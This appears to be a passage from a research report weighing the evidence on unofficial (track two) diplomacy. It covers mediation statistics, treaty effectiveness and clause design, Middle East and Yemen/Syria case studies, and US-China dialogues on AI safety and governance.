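Statistical studies cover far more cases than ozone and climate, so they can show whether a pattern holds beyond these famous examples. They have not yet covered unofficial talks about a new technology. The closest evidence comes from research on peace mediation, which often involves private go-betweens, and on treaties and international organisations in general.

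### Official and unofficial mediators

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) made the first large statistical comparison of official mediation in conflicts (by states and international organisations) and unofficial mediation (by private individuals and non-governmental organisations). Official efforts tended to be the most effective. Böhmelt attributes this to leverage and resources, since a government can offer aid or threaten to withhold it. Official and unofficial efforts together could do better than either alone, which supports the usual advice that unofficial, or track two, talks should supplement official ones.

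Böhmelt's follow-up, *Disaggregating Mediations* (2011), argues that adding mediators helps only up to a point, and that mediators who distrust one another bring their quarrels into the talks.

Simply comparing the success rates of mediated and unmediated conflicts would have been misleading, because mediators tend to take on the harder ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard conflicts settle 20 percent of the time without a mediator and 35 percent with one, while easy conflicts settle 60 percent of the time without one. If mediators work only on hard conflicts, 35 percent of mediated conflicts will settle, compared with 60 percent of the rest. Mediation will look harmful even though it raised the chance of settlement in hard conflicts by 15 percentage points.

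If researchers could measure how hard each conflict was, they could compare like with like. But some of the difficulty is hidden, such as whether a leader privately wants to stop fighting. Böhmelt therefore used a selection model, which works in two stages. The first stage estimates which conflicts get a mediator. The second estimates what makes mediation succeed, with a correction for the hidden factors that influence both. In its simplest form, the expected outcome y of a mediated conflict is

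$$E(y \mid \text{mediated}) = \beta x + \rho\sigma\lambda$$

Here x stands for things the researcher can measure, such as the type of mediator, and β for their effects. The term λ comes from the first stage and is largest for conflicts that got a mediator even though they seemed unlikely to get one. The correlation between the unmeasured causes of getting a mediator and the unmeasured causes of success is ρ, and σ is the spread of the unmeasured causes of success. If the two sets of causes are unrelated, ρ is zero and the correction disappears.

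To work reliably, the model needs a variable that affects whether a mediator gets involved but not whether the mediation succeeds. Vance and Ritter's *Is peace a missing value or a zero?* (2014) cites Böhmelt's study as one of many that use the method. It reviews more than 20 such articles in political science and finds that hardly any justified their choice of this variable. When Vance and Ritter reanalysed a study of how severe disputes between states become, the only candidate was whether the two states were allies, which could easily affect a dispute's severity as well as whether it starts. A poor choice can bias the results more than ignoring selection altogether, so Böhmelt's findings depend on assumptions that his data cannot fully confirm.

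Research on civil wars also suggests that selection matters. Pospieszna and Schneider (2014), in *Dispute or Mediator*, examined every mediation attempt in civil wars between 1945 and 2004 and found that the mediated disputes were not a random sample. The published version, *Dispute or Mediator?*, reports that mediation worked better when several parties mediated and when mediators used more forceful strategies, even after correcting for selection. Attempts initiated by a third party were more likely to fail than those the warring sides had proposed. Realists would expect this, since a side that asks for mediation probably already wants a deal.

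Mediation is an imperfect guide to making rules for a technology. Mediators come from outside the dispute, whereas the experts in a US-China dialogue come from the two rival countries, and no third country has much leverage over either. Researchers can check whether a ceasefire followed a round of mediation, but a rule on AI might take ten years to negotiate and need revision soon afterwards. It would also require companies to change what they do.

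Selection may work in the opposite direction for unofficial talks. If governments tolerate these talks mostly when they already want better relations, the talks will look more effective than they are.

### Which treaties achieved their aims

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews the quantitative research on the effects of treaties. Hoffman's team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. They combined the results of the 82 better studies statistically, in a meta-analysis.

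Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, cites studies that associated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade with a large fall in child labour, but the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase.

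Outside trade and finance, the team compared four features that negotiators can choose: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, meaning measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's bodies, was associated with better results. The finding supports Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's case for enforcement and fits the success of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits.

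The team announced some of these comparisons before it had the results. In its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, it planned to compare treaties by policy area and by strength of enforcement. This makes it less likely that the researchers tried many comparisons and reported only those that happened to show a difference.

The study is much less conclusive about security treaties, for several reasons. It covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. When nearly every country has joined a treaty, few outsiders remain to compare with its members. The underlying studies also could not randomly assign countries to treaties. Governments may accept enforcement mainly where they already intend to comply, or where the gains are large enough to make compliance easy, so adding an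 enforcement clause to a different treaty might not have the same effect.

Combining outcomes as different as child labour and trade also creates a problem. The team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. An effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1 has a Z of 3, and so does an effect of 3 with a standard error of 1. A high Z can therefore mean a large effect or a precise estimate of a small one. This makes the method better for testing whether treaties have detectable effects than for measuring how much they help.

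Poirier and Hoffman conclude that future treaties without enforcement, other than those on trade and finance, are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". This goes further than the evidence, because failing to detect an effect does not show that there was none, particularly for treaties meant to prevent rare events such as a nuclear or biological attack.

Studies found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think this may be because governments influence one another while they negotiate. If so, a political commitment might achieve much of what a treaty does. The 1996 test ban is a possible example, because most states have observed it even though it is not in force. But governments may also sign when they have already decided to change their policy, in which case signing would not have caused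 the change.

Smaller negotiating forums also seemed to produce more effective treaties, but it is hard to tell whether the size of the forum or the subject of the treaty made the difference. Economic organisations such as the World Trade Organization also did better than United Nations agencies, and they deal with the subjects on which treaties work best. The finding is therefore an uncertain basis for beginning negotiations with only a few AI powers.

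### Clauses on duration, exit and monitoring

Treaties also differ in how long governments mean them to last. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series. They date from 1925 to 2004 and cover economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group recorded the clauses in each agreement and a separate group judged the problem it was meant to solve, so that neither judgment would influence the other.

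Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), and its opening chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, report the following shares.

| Clause | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Some kind of flexibility | 96 percent of the sample |
| A fixed term | More than 80 percent of economic agreements, just over half of environmental ones |
| Withdrawal | The average agreement has such a clause |
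| Monitoring | Just over half of all agreements |
| A role for an international organisation in monitoring | 63 percent of disarmament agreements, less than a quarter of other security agreements |
| Settlement of disputes | About half of all agreements, less than a third of environmental ones |
| Formal punishment | Almost half of economic and human rights agreements, far fewer environmental and security ones |

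Agreements therefore normally allow withdrawal, as the Cold War arms treaties did. Most agreements also create no new intergovernmental body, so they never reach the last step on the five-step path, a standing institution.

Koremenos argues that governments give an agreement a fixed term when they cannot predict who will gain from it later. Her example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which divided exports by quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to preserve their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. A limited term made a bargain possible because everyone knew the quotas would be open to renegotiation. Governments changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, reducing Brazil's share from 39.2 to 30.8 percent overall.

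The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with a fixed term. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but states without nuclear weapons resisted, and the negotiators settled on 25 years from its entry into force in 1970. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely. The limited term gave reluctant governments time to see how the treaty worked. Many governments would probably want the same from a first agreement on AI.

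Researchers can easily mistake such planned endings for failures. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), the legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared American treaties with executive agreements using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to estimate how long patients live after a diagnosis. In any given year, treaties were less likely than executive agreements to disappear from the official American list of treaties in force. He took this as evidence that treaties are a more serious commitment.

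Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objected that Nyarko had not accounted for how long the parties intended an agreement to last. Many of the executive agreements were short food-supply deals that the two governments often replaced when they expired. The United States and Taiwan made four such deals between 1957 and 1967. Among the 76 agreements in her sample that included the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. She did not rerun Nyarko's analysis with intended duration included, so treaties may still last longer for other reasons. Her objection is still a good one and implies that researchers should study successive agreements as a series. By that standard, the expiry of START I in 2009 was an interruption, because New START followed. New START expired in 2026 and no agreement has replaced it yet, so the series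 has ended for now.

Counting clauses has limits too. A short agreement on fighting locusts counts as much in the sample as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, so it can't show which clauses prevented agreement. A missing clause may also mean less than it seems to. Koremenos (2011) notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has no provisions for punishment, whereas the coffee agreements describe it in great detail. She argues that negotiators sometimes leave such provisions out deliberately, in which case governments may still expect violations to have consequences.

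### Organisations that die or stop working

A permanent secretariat does not guarantee that an agreement will last, because international organisations often disappear. In *Death of International Organizations* (2020), the Cambridge political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni studied 561 intergovernmental organisations founded since 1815. More than a third had ceased to exist by 2015. Outside shocks, such as major wars, were a leading cause.

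Julia Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018) classified about 52 percent of the international economic organisations it examined as alive, 10 percent as dead and 38 percent as "zombies", which may still hold meetings and employ people but make little progress towards their aims. A researcher who checked only whether these organisations still existed would find that about 90 percent had survived, although only about half were working.

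Gray attributes much of the difference to staff, since organisations did better when they could attract capable people and had some freedom from their member states. This is encouraging for designers of an AI institution, but cause and effect may run both ways, because capable people prefer to work at active organisations. The organisations she studied also mostly dealt with trade and economic integration, and member states might allow the staff of an AI inspectorate much less freedom.

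The end of an organisation is not always a failure either. The League of Nations dissolved itself in 1946, but the United Nations had already taken over its main purpose. A table listing only when organisations were founded and dissolved would show one failure and one new institution, without the connection between them.

### More non-binding agreements, fewer new treaties

Governments appear to be making fewer large treaties. Joost Pauwelyn, Ramses Wessel and Jan Wouters counted the new multilateral treaties deposited with the United Nations secretary-general in *When Structures Become Shackles* (2014). The number had been around 35 in each decade since the 1950s, but fell to 20 between 2000 and 2010. Some of this decline may have happened because many subjects already had a treaty, which governments can amend instead of negotiating a new one.

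Non-binding agreements have become more common. Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway collected more than 3,000 American examples for *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), including joint statements and formal texts. They found that several of the most important recent American agreements were wholly or largely non-binding.

The rate of growth is hard to establish, because for a long time the US government did not keep a central record of these agreements. Since 2023 American law has required officials to report the more significant ones to Congress, so future counts may rise partly because officials are reporting more. Researchers also cannot easily compare how long treaties and joint statements last, because a statement that falls into disuse usually has no recorded end.

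### The missing list of dialogues

Nobody has a full list of track two dialogues, so nobody knows what share of them led to a treaty. Pugwash and Oslo are famous largely because agreements followed, while a dialogue that ran out of money after four meetings may have left only a grant report. The best-known cases are therefore a biased sample.

The effect can be very large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that historians know of 20 dialogues and that a treaty followed eight of them. A researcher then searches archives and finds another 180, of which only four preceded a treaty.

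| Invented example | Dialogues | Followed by a treaty | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous dialogues | 20 | 8 | 40 percent |
| Forgotten dialogues | 180 | 4 | About 2 percent |
| All dialogues | 200 | 12 | 6 percent |

The size of the error depends on how much more likely people are to remember a success than a failure. Let r be that ratio. Then

$$\text{apparent odds of success} = r \times \text{true odds of success}$$

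In the example, historians remembered eight of the 12 successes but only 12 of the 188 failures, so r is about 10. The same 40 percent success rate among remembered cases would imply a true rate of 25 percent if r were 2, and about 1 percent if r were 50. Without a list of failures, nobody can estimate r for real dialogues.

Even the corrected 6 percent would overstate the effect of the talks, because some of those governments would have signed anyway. Suppose the researcher also found 200 similar disputes in which no experts met, and eight of them (4 percent) ended in a treaty. The talks would then be associated with a gain of two percentage points. If governments had allowed talks mainly where relations were already improving, the true gain would be smaller. Even a small gain might be worth having, since a few meetings cost very little compared with an arms race.

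Secrecy could bias the record the other way, because some dialogues may have influenced an agreement without outsiders learning of them. Others had aims besides treaties, such as keeping contacts open during a crisis. But researchers cannot assume that these hidden successes balance the forgotten failures.

Foundations could provide part of the missing list of meetings, because they know which ones they paid for, including those that produced no results. They could publish the dates, countries and subjects without naming participants or revealing what anyone said. Ideally they would record each dialogue when it began, before anyone knew how it would end.

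## What participants and organisers report

Until foundations publish such records, most evidence about unofficial talks has to come from the people who organised or attended them. They know things that no database contains, such as who briefed whom and which proposals officials ignored. But they remember their own part best, and many have a reason to report success because they will soon be applying for another grant. According to a student research paper, *Track Two Diplomacy Transfer in the Middle East Peace Process* (Carson, 2012), practitioners have also written most of the literature. Researchers have been asking for better evaluation for years. USIP's *Track 2 Dialogues Evidence Review Paper* cites one review of dialogue between groups that called for it, and another that assessed the state of the field a decade later.

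### Water and Jerusalem

Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four unofficial Israeli-Palestinian initiatives, on water and on the future of Jerusalem, to see what reached the official negotiations. The organisers relied mainly on inviting influential people, whom they expected to pass the results on.

The initiatives affected how the official negotiations ran more than what they produced. Participants learned things that proved useful in the official talks, but ideas from the meetings influenced the outcome only once. That time, the organisers had carried out their plans for passing ideas to the official talks well, the negotiators were open to outside information, and there was political will. One barrier was that people and ideas from the meetings did not reach both official teams equally, and a proposal that only one delegation already knows can easily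 look like that delegation's own.

*Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) concludes from these cases that even with influential participants, someone had to visit the mediators, work closely with particular negotiators, or get a participant into the official talks as an adviser.

Only one initiative succeeded, and it had all the favourable conditions, so nobody can tell which condition mattered most. Realists would pick political will. The evidence is stronger that working with influential people is not enough, because the organisers of all four initiatives did so and in most cases had little effect on the outcome.

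### Oslo and the projects around it

The unofficial Oslo talks led to a signed accord. Israeli academics began meeting representatives of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in Norway in early 1993, when the Israeli government was not yet willing to negotiate with the PLO directly. Israeli officials joined the talks that spring, and the two sides signed the accord in September. It provided for limited Palestinian self-government and put off the hardest subjects, including Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders.

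In 1995, an Israeli extremist murdered Yitzhak Rabin, the prime minister who had signed the accord. Talks on a final settlement failed at Camp David in July 2000, and a violent Palestinian uprising, the second intifada, began that September. Çuhadar and Dayton hold the official process mainly responsible. They report little agreement on what went wrong, and the explanations they list include uncommitted leaders, badly prepared negotiators and the design of the American mediation.

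Some critics blame Oslo's method, arguing that it depended too much on secret talks among a few people and did too little to win over the Israeli and Palestinian publics. To find out what other unofficial work was under way, Çuhadar and Dayton compiled an inventory of 79 initiatives between 1992 and 2004.

| Period | Aimed at ideas for a settlement | Aimed at relationships | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
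| Before the accord | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| From the accord to the uprising | 28 | 14 | 2 |
| After the uprising began | 9 | 14 | 2 |

The inventory only partly supports the critics. Of the 44 initiatives in the middle period, 32 involved only professionals and other elites, but 11 involved ordinary people, such as students, so organisers had not ignored the public.

Work on a settlement then declined along with the official talks. The number of such projects fell from four a year in the middle period, which lasted about seven years, to a little over two a year in the last, which lasted about four. Projects on relationships became more frequent. Organisers seem to have followed politics at least as much as they influenced it, and some turned to the public because no negotiators were left to advise. For example, the group behind the Geneva Initiative, an unofficial model peace agreement, worked through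 insiders during the official talks and later campaigned for public support.

Çuhadar and Dayton also interviewed 19 practitioners and held two workshops, each with ten more. Most of those who wanted to influence officials put their effort into choosing the right participants, but had only vague ideas of how these people would change policy. Few showed much interest in how officials made decisions. One Israeli group that did have a plan took its ideas on Jerusalem to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit. The mediators tried some of them in the negotiations, but the summit failed.

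Nearly half of the practitioners worried about inviting the "usual suspects", people who already favoured a negotiated peace. Some added that competition for donors' money discouraged them from working together.

Thirty-five of the 39 practitioners thought psychological factors such as distrust and prejudice were central to the conflict. Only eight, most of them Palestinian, mentioned unequal power and the Israeli occupation. One practitioner who considered the occupation the main cause nevertheless ran a project on prejudice. Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that donors' preferences may explain such choices, and that an unofficial meeting can do little about an occupation. The difference between Palestinian and other answers shows that findings can depend on whom researchers ask. De Vries and Maoz's *Tracking for peace*, for example, examined the obstacles to political influence through the experiences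 of Israeli-Jewish participants.

### Yemen and Syria

In some conflicts, there are hardly any official talks for an idea to reach. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) examines this problem in Yemen and Syria, where the official processes had stalled. It draws on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants who had attended, organised or funded peace efforts. UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality, commissioned the study and had supported several of the groups in it, so it had an interest in a favourable result. But the study found that people in both countries were trying to move ideas from unofficial to official talks and mostly failing.

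One interviewee had belonged to a group of Syrian experts that met twice. The group gave its conclusions, without names, to the United Nations envoy, who passed them to the government and the opposition. Nobody told the experts what happened next, and the interviewee guessed that the government had "binned" the conclusions.

The link was closer in Yemen, where the envoy's office sometimes suggested subjects for unofficial meetings, sent observers and received reports. The organiser who described this doubted that it could achieve much while there were no delegations to negotiate. Another organiser found Saudi and Emirati officials hard to reach, so talked to think tanks and universities in their countries instead, expecting the governments to pay attention. The organiser admitted that this did not necessarily change anyone's mind, but said it was a way to float ideas and gauge the reaction.

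The clearest evidence comes from documents, because researchers can compare their wording. In 2015 the United Nations Security Council issued a statement on Syria that included wording from women leaders. After campaigning by women activists, women received nearly 30 percent of the seats on the committee that was to work on Syria's constitution. During talks on Yemen in Sweden, a group of Yemeni women met the envoy every morning, heard how the negotiations were going and made suggestions. Someone who was there said that parts of the resulting roadmap came directly from the group, but this is harder to check.

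Most of these successes concerned women's participation, not the terms for ending the fighting. Governments and mediators could grant participation without settling the war.

Paffenholz and Hashem say the stalled official talks are the main obstacle. One interviewee said that Syrian civil society representatives had struggled to meet the warring parties because "there was no table, no room". Interviewees also complained of irregular funding, poor coordination and threats against participants, especially women. Several called the warring parties unreceptive, but one organiser described the Yemeni parties as "receptive and responsive", perhaps because organisers have better access than participants or more reason to sound hopeful.

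Carson had a similar problem with two later Israeli-Palestinian projects, on Jerusalem's Old City and on an international security force. Both had participants with close ties to officials, but it was hard to judge whether transfer had worked because no official negotiations were under way. A proposal can also stay useful for years, as the seismologists' work on a test ban did, but an evaluation at the end of a grant would record it as a failure.

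In Yemen and Syria, the United Nations envoy usually carried ideas from the unofficial meetings to the official ones. The United States and China have no such mediator, so participants in their unofficial dialogues have to reach each government separately.

### Testing ideas between great powers

The best recent testimony about talks between great powers comes from Sarah Beran, who was in government when American officials floated ideas in unofficial dialogues before negotiating the return of military talks with China. She told NPR, in a story republished by KPBS, that the ideas concerned the level at which the talks might resume and the subjects they might cover. She could see from her post what happened to the ideas after the meetings, which most participants cannot. She is the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs its own dialogues, so she is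 not a neutral witness.

Her account supports the fairly narrow claim that the dialogues gave officials who already wanted to resume the talks an easy way to find out what China might accept. It does not show whether the two presidents would have restored military contacts at their November 2023 summit without this preparation.

A person interviewed by Founders Pledge called ideas raised at unofficial meetings "trial balloons". If the other side reacts badly, diplomats can drop the idea without embarrassment because no government has formally proposed it.

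Founders Pledge also reports a case in which the message came from China. In 2020 some Chinese military officers apparently feared an American attack in the South China Sea. A former American policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time said that China raised this fear in unofficial dialogues and that Pentagon leaders heard about it. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, then reassured his Chinese counterpart by telephone. This account comes from one anonymous source. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence reports had prompted his calls, so the dialogues may have been only one of several warnings.

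Official channels can fail in a crisis. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls that when a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried the military telephone link and the Chinese side did not connect the call. A private contact might answer, but could not promise anything on a government's behalf.

### Seven routes to influence, and their price

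The Founders Pledge review, based on the literature and on interviews with organisers, participants and policymakers, describes seven ways in which a dialogue might reduce the risk of a catastrophe:

1. The two sides exchange information about their intentions and capabilities, and may come to trust each other more.
2. Experts solve technical problems for overworked diplomats.
3. Participants gain knowledge that governments later need, and some take government jobs.
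4. The meetings prepare official talks or run alongside them.
5. Contacts survive a change of government.
6. Officials hear about a danger they had neglected.
7. Participants can pass messages in a crisis.

The author considers the sixth route the strongest, because one meeting can alert influential people in several countries to a danger. It may also be the only route open to a foreign foundation in China, where paying for policy advocacy is legally and politically difficult. Delegations can also compete. If one keeps arriving with long research reports, the other may start its own research to avoid embarrassment.

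That argument is plausible, but the review doesn't test it against cases where officials heard a warning and did nothing. The author acknowledges that the evidence only partly validates the seven routes, and that self-promotion makes some claims hard to judge. For example, Henry Kissinger noticed Soviet hostility towards China at Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, and he later helped Nixon exploit the split between the two countries. The author accepts that Kissinger, or any other national security adviser, might have seen the opportunity without Pugwash.

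Founders Pledge funds such meetings itself. It has made or advised on grants of $100,000 each for US-China dialogues run by Carnegie China and the Brookings Institution, and $200,000 for talks on nuclear risks. A session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, including travel, hotels, meals and briefings, so a dialogue that met twice a year for five years would cost between $1 million and $3 million. This is very little compared with a defence budget, and even a small chance of preventing a disaster could justify it. However, the low cost is not evidence that the meetings have such a chance.

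Nearly all the organisers and participants interviewed insisted on meeting in person, and several recommended evening drinks. Chinese participants often read out prepared statements in the formal sessions and speak more freely afterwards. The author therefore defends good hotels and business-class flights as a way to attract senior people and get them talking. The evidence for this comes from people who take those flights, so it may be biased.

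Dialogues can also do harm. One interviewee said that some were "stacked with collectors" working for Chinese intelligence. The author thinks this can help, since an intelligence report may get a reassuring message to the leadership quickly. But lies can reach a government the same way, and a government that believes an exaggerated claim about a rival's weapons may speed up its own programme. Founders Pledge advises organisers to brief participants beforehand, question them afterwards, ask for evidence, and keep their governments informed. Comparing claims across several dialogues would also help, but the organisers hardly coordinate.

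### Early advice for AI dialogues

In *International AI safety dialogues* (October 2023), Guest, Aird and Heide gave advice to organisers of such meetings, at a time when there had been few to learn from. They drew on comparable past events, research on track two and their own experience. Their recommendations are informed judgement that nobody had yet tested on a series of AI meetings.

They had in mind a meeting of mainly technical experts from the United States, China and perhaps other countries, without official representatives. The subject would be catastrophes caused by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Keeping the subject this narrow would leave time to discuss it properly.

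Guest and colleagues want participants to investigate questions together instead of bargaining. If the whole group gets stuck, the organisers can split it into smaller ones. They can also prepare glossaries of technical terms and hold the meetings in a country on good terms with both sides, such as Singapore or Switzerland. Participants should understand how little influence their counterparts may have. Otherwise, a researcher who argues for caution may seem dishonest if his employer releases a risky model a month later.

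People speak more freely if nobody knows they attended, but outsiders have less reason to believe an anonymous group. As a compromise, the organisers could name only some of the participants and publish a summary. The summary might also show each side that the other side's experts share its worries, which would weaken the argument that safety measures are pointless because the rival will never take any.

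The guidance identifies three ways in which a meeting could backfire:

- Participants may leave more excited about powerful AI, or more worried about losing a race, than they were before. Guest and colleagues suggest avoiding military uses for this reason.
- Officials or the public may accuse participants of dealing with an adversary, which could damage the influence of the people most concerned about safety.
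- Technical insights may spread. This could speed up AI development and put dangerous know-how in more hands, and employers who fear it may forbid their staff to attend.

Some of this advice is hard to reconcile with the evidence from the Middle East. Technical experts without official roles may have a better discussion, but Çuhadar found that ideas made it into an outcome only when someone had also tried to influence the negotiators. An organiser could keep officials out of the meeting and have them briefed afterwards, but at least one participant on each side would need access to them.

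### A poll of negotiators and unofficial participants

In research at GovAI, an AI policy institute, Jay Kimmel asked two groups of experts what the American and Chinese governments could usefully discuss. One group had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden, and the other was involved in ongoing track two work on AI safety. The newsletter ChinaTalk published the results shortly before the September 2026 summit.

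The experts rated twelve topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility and value. Feasibility meant the chance that a dialogue between the governments could lead to meaningful progress, given the many ways such dialogues fail. Value meant the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former participants in official talks rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement in 2024. The other was using new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software. The track two group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

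Four topics led when Kimmel combined feasibility and value:

- the risk that AI models help someone to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons;
- biosecurity controls on models;
- risks from non-state actors, such as terrorists;
- renewed talks on nuclear risk.

Kimmel thinks the first three did well because experts can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly coincide. He proposes a working group that would start with low-cost information sharing. But of the four, only nuclear risk had passed 50 percent for feasibility among the former participants in official talks. Repairing open-source software had also passed 50 percent but was not among the leaders, so the topics where progress seems likely are not always the most important.

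The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 5 is 3, so "above 50 percent" presumably means an average above 3. This average summarises opinions and is not a forecast that talks will succeed more than half the time.

The number of respondents matters as well. In describing the poll, Kimmel says who belonged to the two groups but not how many people each contained. If individual ratings have a spread (standard deviation) of s and the groups have n₁ and n₂ members, the uncertainty in the gap between their averages is roughly

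$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

With a spread of one point and ten people in each group, the standard error of the gap between the groups' averages is about 0.45 points. A gap on a single topic would have to be about 0.9 points, nearly a quarter of the whole scale, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 40 people in each group, a gap of about 0.45 points would be enough. The same pattern across nearly all twelve topics is more convincing than a gap on one, but the topics are not independent evidence because the same people answered every question.

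If the gap is real, it may exist because the two groups know different things. People who have negotiated with China have seen talks collapse after unrelated events, such as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. They also remember the 2015 promise not to steal commercial secrets online, which Kimmel calls short-lived and unenforceable. But their experience comes mostly from other subjects and earlier years. Track two participants know more about the technology and have probably heard Chinese experts discuss it more recently. However, they may be hearing from the Chinese experts most inclined to cooperate, who do not decide their government's policy.

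Selection could produce the same gap, because people who think talks are hopeless seldom spend time on unofficial ones. This is the "usual suspects" problem again. Self-interest could also influence views on both sides. Someone whose work depends on grants for dialogues has a reason to believe in them, and a former official whose talks achieved little has a reason to think that nobody could have done better.

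All three explanations probably contribute, and the former officials' doubts deserve more weight on whether governments will act than on which AI risks are worth discussing. A second poll could better separate the explanations by including people who have done both kinds of work, as Beran has, and people who have just joined a dialogue. If newcomers were already as hopeful as veterans, selection would be the more likely cause. Both groups could also forecast specific events, such as whether a government working group on biosecurity will meet by the end of 2027, so that researchers could later check which group was more accurate.

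## Unofficial and official AI talks between China and the United States

Chinese and American experts have met regularly to discuss AI and national security since 2019, almost five years before their governments first held official talks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. The two governments resumed talks in 2026, partly because a new American model had alarmed both, and in September they agreed on a dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents.

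### The unofficial dialogues

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy opened their dialogue in October 2019. Its leading figures were John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Participants have discussed military uses of AI and worked on a shared glossary, because translated terms often mean slightly different things to the two sides.

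The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together more scientists than security specialists. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known Western AI researchers, convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. The group met four times between 2023 and 2025 and published a statement after each meeting.

| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
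| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of the most capable models, government tracking of AI incidents, and at least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks, or deceive their developers |
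| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements between national safety authorities on emergencies, including incident reports; proof of safety from developers; independent research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety checks before release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |

Fu Ying and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton both signed the Beijing statement. The signatories come close to Haas's definition of an epistemic community, because they share a view of the danger and want similar rules. But organisers tend to invite people who might sign, so the signatories' agreement is weak evidence of what most Chinese or American researchers think.

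At least one of them had Xi Jinping's attention. In June 2024 Xi wrote Yao a letter praising his work as a scientist and teacher, which state media published. The letter does not show that Xi had read the red lines. If Evangelista is right about centralised states, such access could matter a great deal, but the letter is weak evidence that Yao gave Xi advice and that Xi took it.

The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of the American, British and Chinese governments. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, convened the talks. In its spring 2024 survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI counted eight track 1.5 or track two dialogues on AI between China and Western countries since 2022, only two of which concentrated on the most advanced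 systems. The survey is a start on the missing list of dialogues, but it does not record what they achieved.

The Chinese government also uses private contacts to send its own messages. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors, Asia Society co-chair John Thornton and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" for AI, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In November he repeated the appeal for cooperation to Americans attending a dialogue between the two countries' political parties, which VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026) describes as a gathering of party representatives, strategists, business people and academics. Both messages started with a minister, whereas the theory of transfer begins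 with experts.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to Fudan University's account of the dialogue. AI was a fairly small part of that summit. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought the White House's main successes were China's promise to curb trade in fentanyl ingredients and the resumption of military talks.

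The delegations met in Geneva six months later. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* records that officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch, because American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials.

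The governments also seem to have wanted different things from the meeting. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The two sides issued no joint statement, and accounts differ on what the meeting was about. Brookings describes a meeting on military applications, while Fudan describes one on AI risks and global governance.

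The Geneva channel and the State Department post whose holder had helped lead it both ended with the Biden administration. Asia Society attributes the channel's end mainly to its staffing.

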